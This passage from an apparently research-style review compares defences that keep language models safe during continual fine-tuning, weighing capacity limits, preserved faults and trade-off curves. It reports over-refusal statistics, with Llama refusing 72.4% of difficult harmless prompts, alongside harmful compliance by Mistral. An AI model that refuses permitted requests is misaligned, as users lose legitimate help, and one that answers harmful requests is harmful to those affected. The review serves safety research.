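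### Running out of directions

A method that protects more directions after every task leaves fewer for the next one. In O-LoRA, for example, if each task's adapter has rank 32 and the matrix has 4,096 input directions, four tasks would use about 3% of those directions and 128 would use them all.

Learning could suffer long before every direction is protected, because different tasks tend to depend on the same directions. Suppose half of every task's gradient, by squared length, lies in the same 100 directions. Protecting those directions after the first task blocks only 2.4% of the space but halves the first-order progress on every later task.

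A developer can avoid running out of unprotected directions for learning by protecting only alignment or by compressing the protected directions, as SafeAnchor does. SafeAnchor scored within about a point of ordinary training across three domains, but three are too few to show whether the unprotected directions would eventually run out.

The sample-selection study used one more task and found no consistent sign of it. After the fourth task, average accuracy on the maths, medical and reading tests was 53.0% with O-LoRA and 61.3% with ordinary training on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 54.5% with O-LoRA and 51.5% with ordinary training. These averages combine old and new tasks, so a low value could also come from forgetting.

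A direct test would be to train copies of a model for 1, 10 and 50 protected rounds, then teach them all the same new task and compare how quickly they learn it. The test would also need copies trained for the same numbers of rounds without protection, because long training can slow a network's learning even without constraints.

### Keeping the reference model's faults

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results for two models with opposite faults show that a defence can preserve the reference model's mistakes. Mistral answered 52.1% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning and still answered 46.7% after three tasks with distillation. Llama initially refused 72.4% of the difficult harmless prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning happened to cut that to 11.1%, but it also made Llama comply with many more harmful requests. Distillation prevented both changes.

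The researchers had filtered the 500 distillation examples to include only requests the original model already handled correctly, so the distillation did not train the models to repeat their mistakes. But holding the model to its old behaviour on those examples seems to have kept its behaviour elsewhere close to the original, including its faults.

Supervised replay could correct Mistral's fault because it taught the model new refusals. It led to far fewer harmful answers than distillation did, and it moved the model's refusal direction (the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts) much further from where it started. The cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.72 with supervised replay and 0.98 with distillation. A defence that preserves the original internal structure may therefore preserve something a developer would rather change.

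A deliberate correction would be stronger evidence than accidental changes during other training. Researchers could take a protected model with a known fault, train it on examples that correct it, and compare the number it needs with the number an unprotected model needs. A model protected by elastic weight consolidation with a fixed anchor should need many more.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

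Most defences have a setting that controls their strength, such as λ in EWC, so comparing two methods at only one setting each can miss that one is better. Suppose one method gives an attack success rate of 10% and a task score of 60%, and another gives 20% and 64%. Neither is better on both measures. At a stronger setting, however, the second method might reach 8% and 61%, which is better than the first method's result on both.

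How much a protection method limits learning depends heavily on its strength setting. In Kaczér and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, maths accuracy was 87.7% with a KL strength of 0.1, 78.3% with 0.3 and 61.3% with 1.0. Testing only one value can therefore greatly understate or overstate the penalty's effect on learning. *Unforgotten Safety* reports one setting for each method, so its poor results for EWC may reflect a bad choice of λ. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado likewise give supervised replay and distillation a weight of 1 each, which doesn't guarantee that the two are equally strong because their losses have different scales.

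Azarbal and colleagues plot a curve for most methods by varying each method's strength. They plot gradient projection as a single point because it has no obvious setting to vary, although SafeAnchor's relaxed projection has one.

The choice of trainable weights can also change the ranking of methods. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) ran five continual-learning methods on small image tasks while training between one and all eight blocks of a network. On average, changing the number of trainable blocks reversed the order of about a quarter of the method pairs on one dataset and about a tenth on another. They did not retune the methods for each number of blocks, so unsuitable settings may explain some of the reversals. The language-model studies also differ in their trainable weights, using LoRA ranks of 8, 16 and 32.

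A fair comparison would tune every method on separate validation data, then compare attack success and over-refusal at equal task scores. It would also plot attack success against task score for ordinary fine-tuning, which takes little extra work because a developer can merge the fine-tuned model with the aligned one in several proportions. A defence is worth the extra effort only if it achieves a better trade-off than this baseline.
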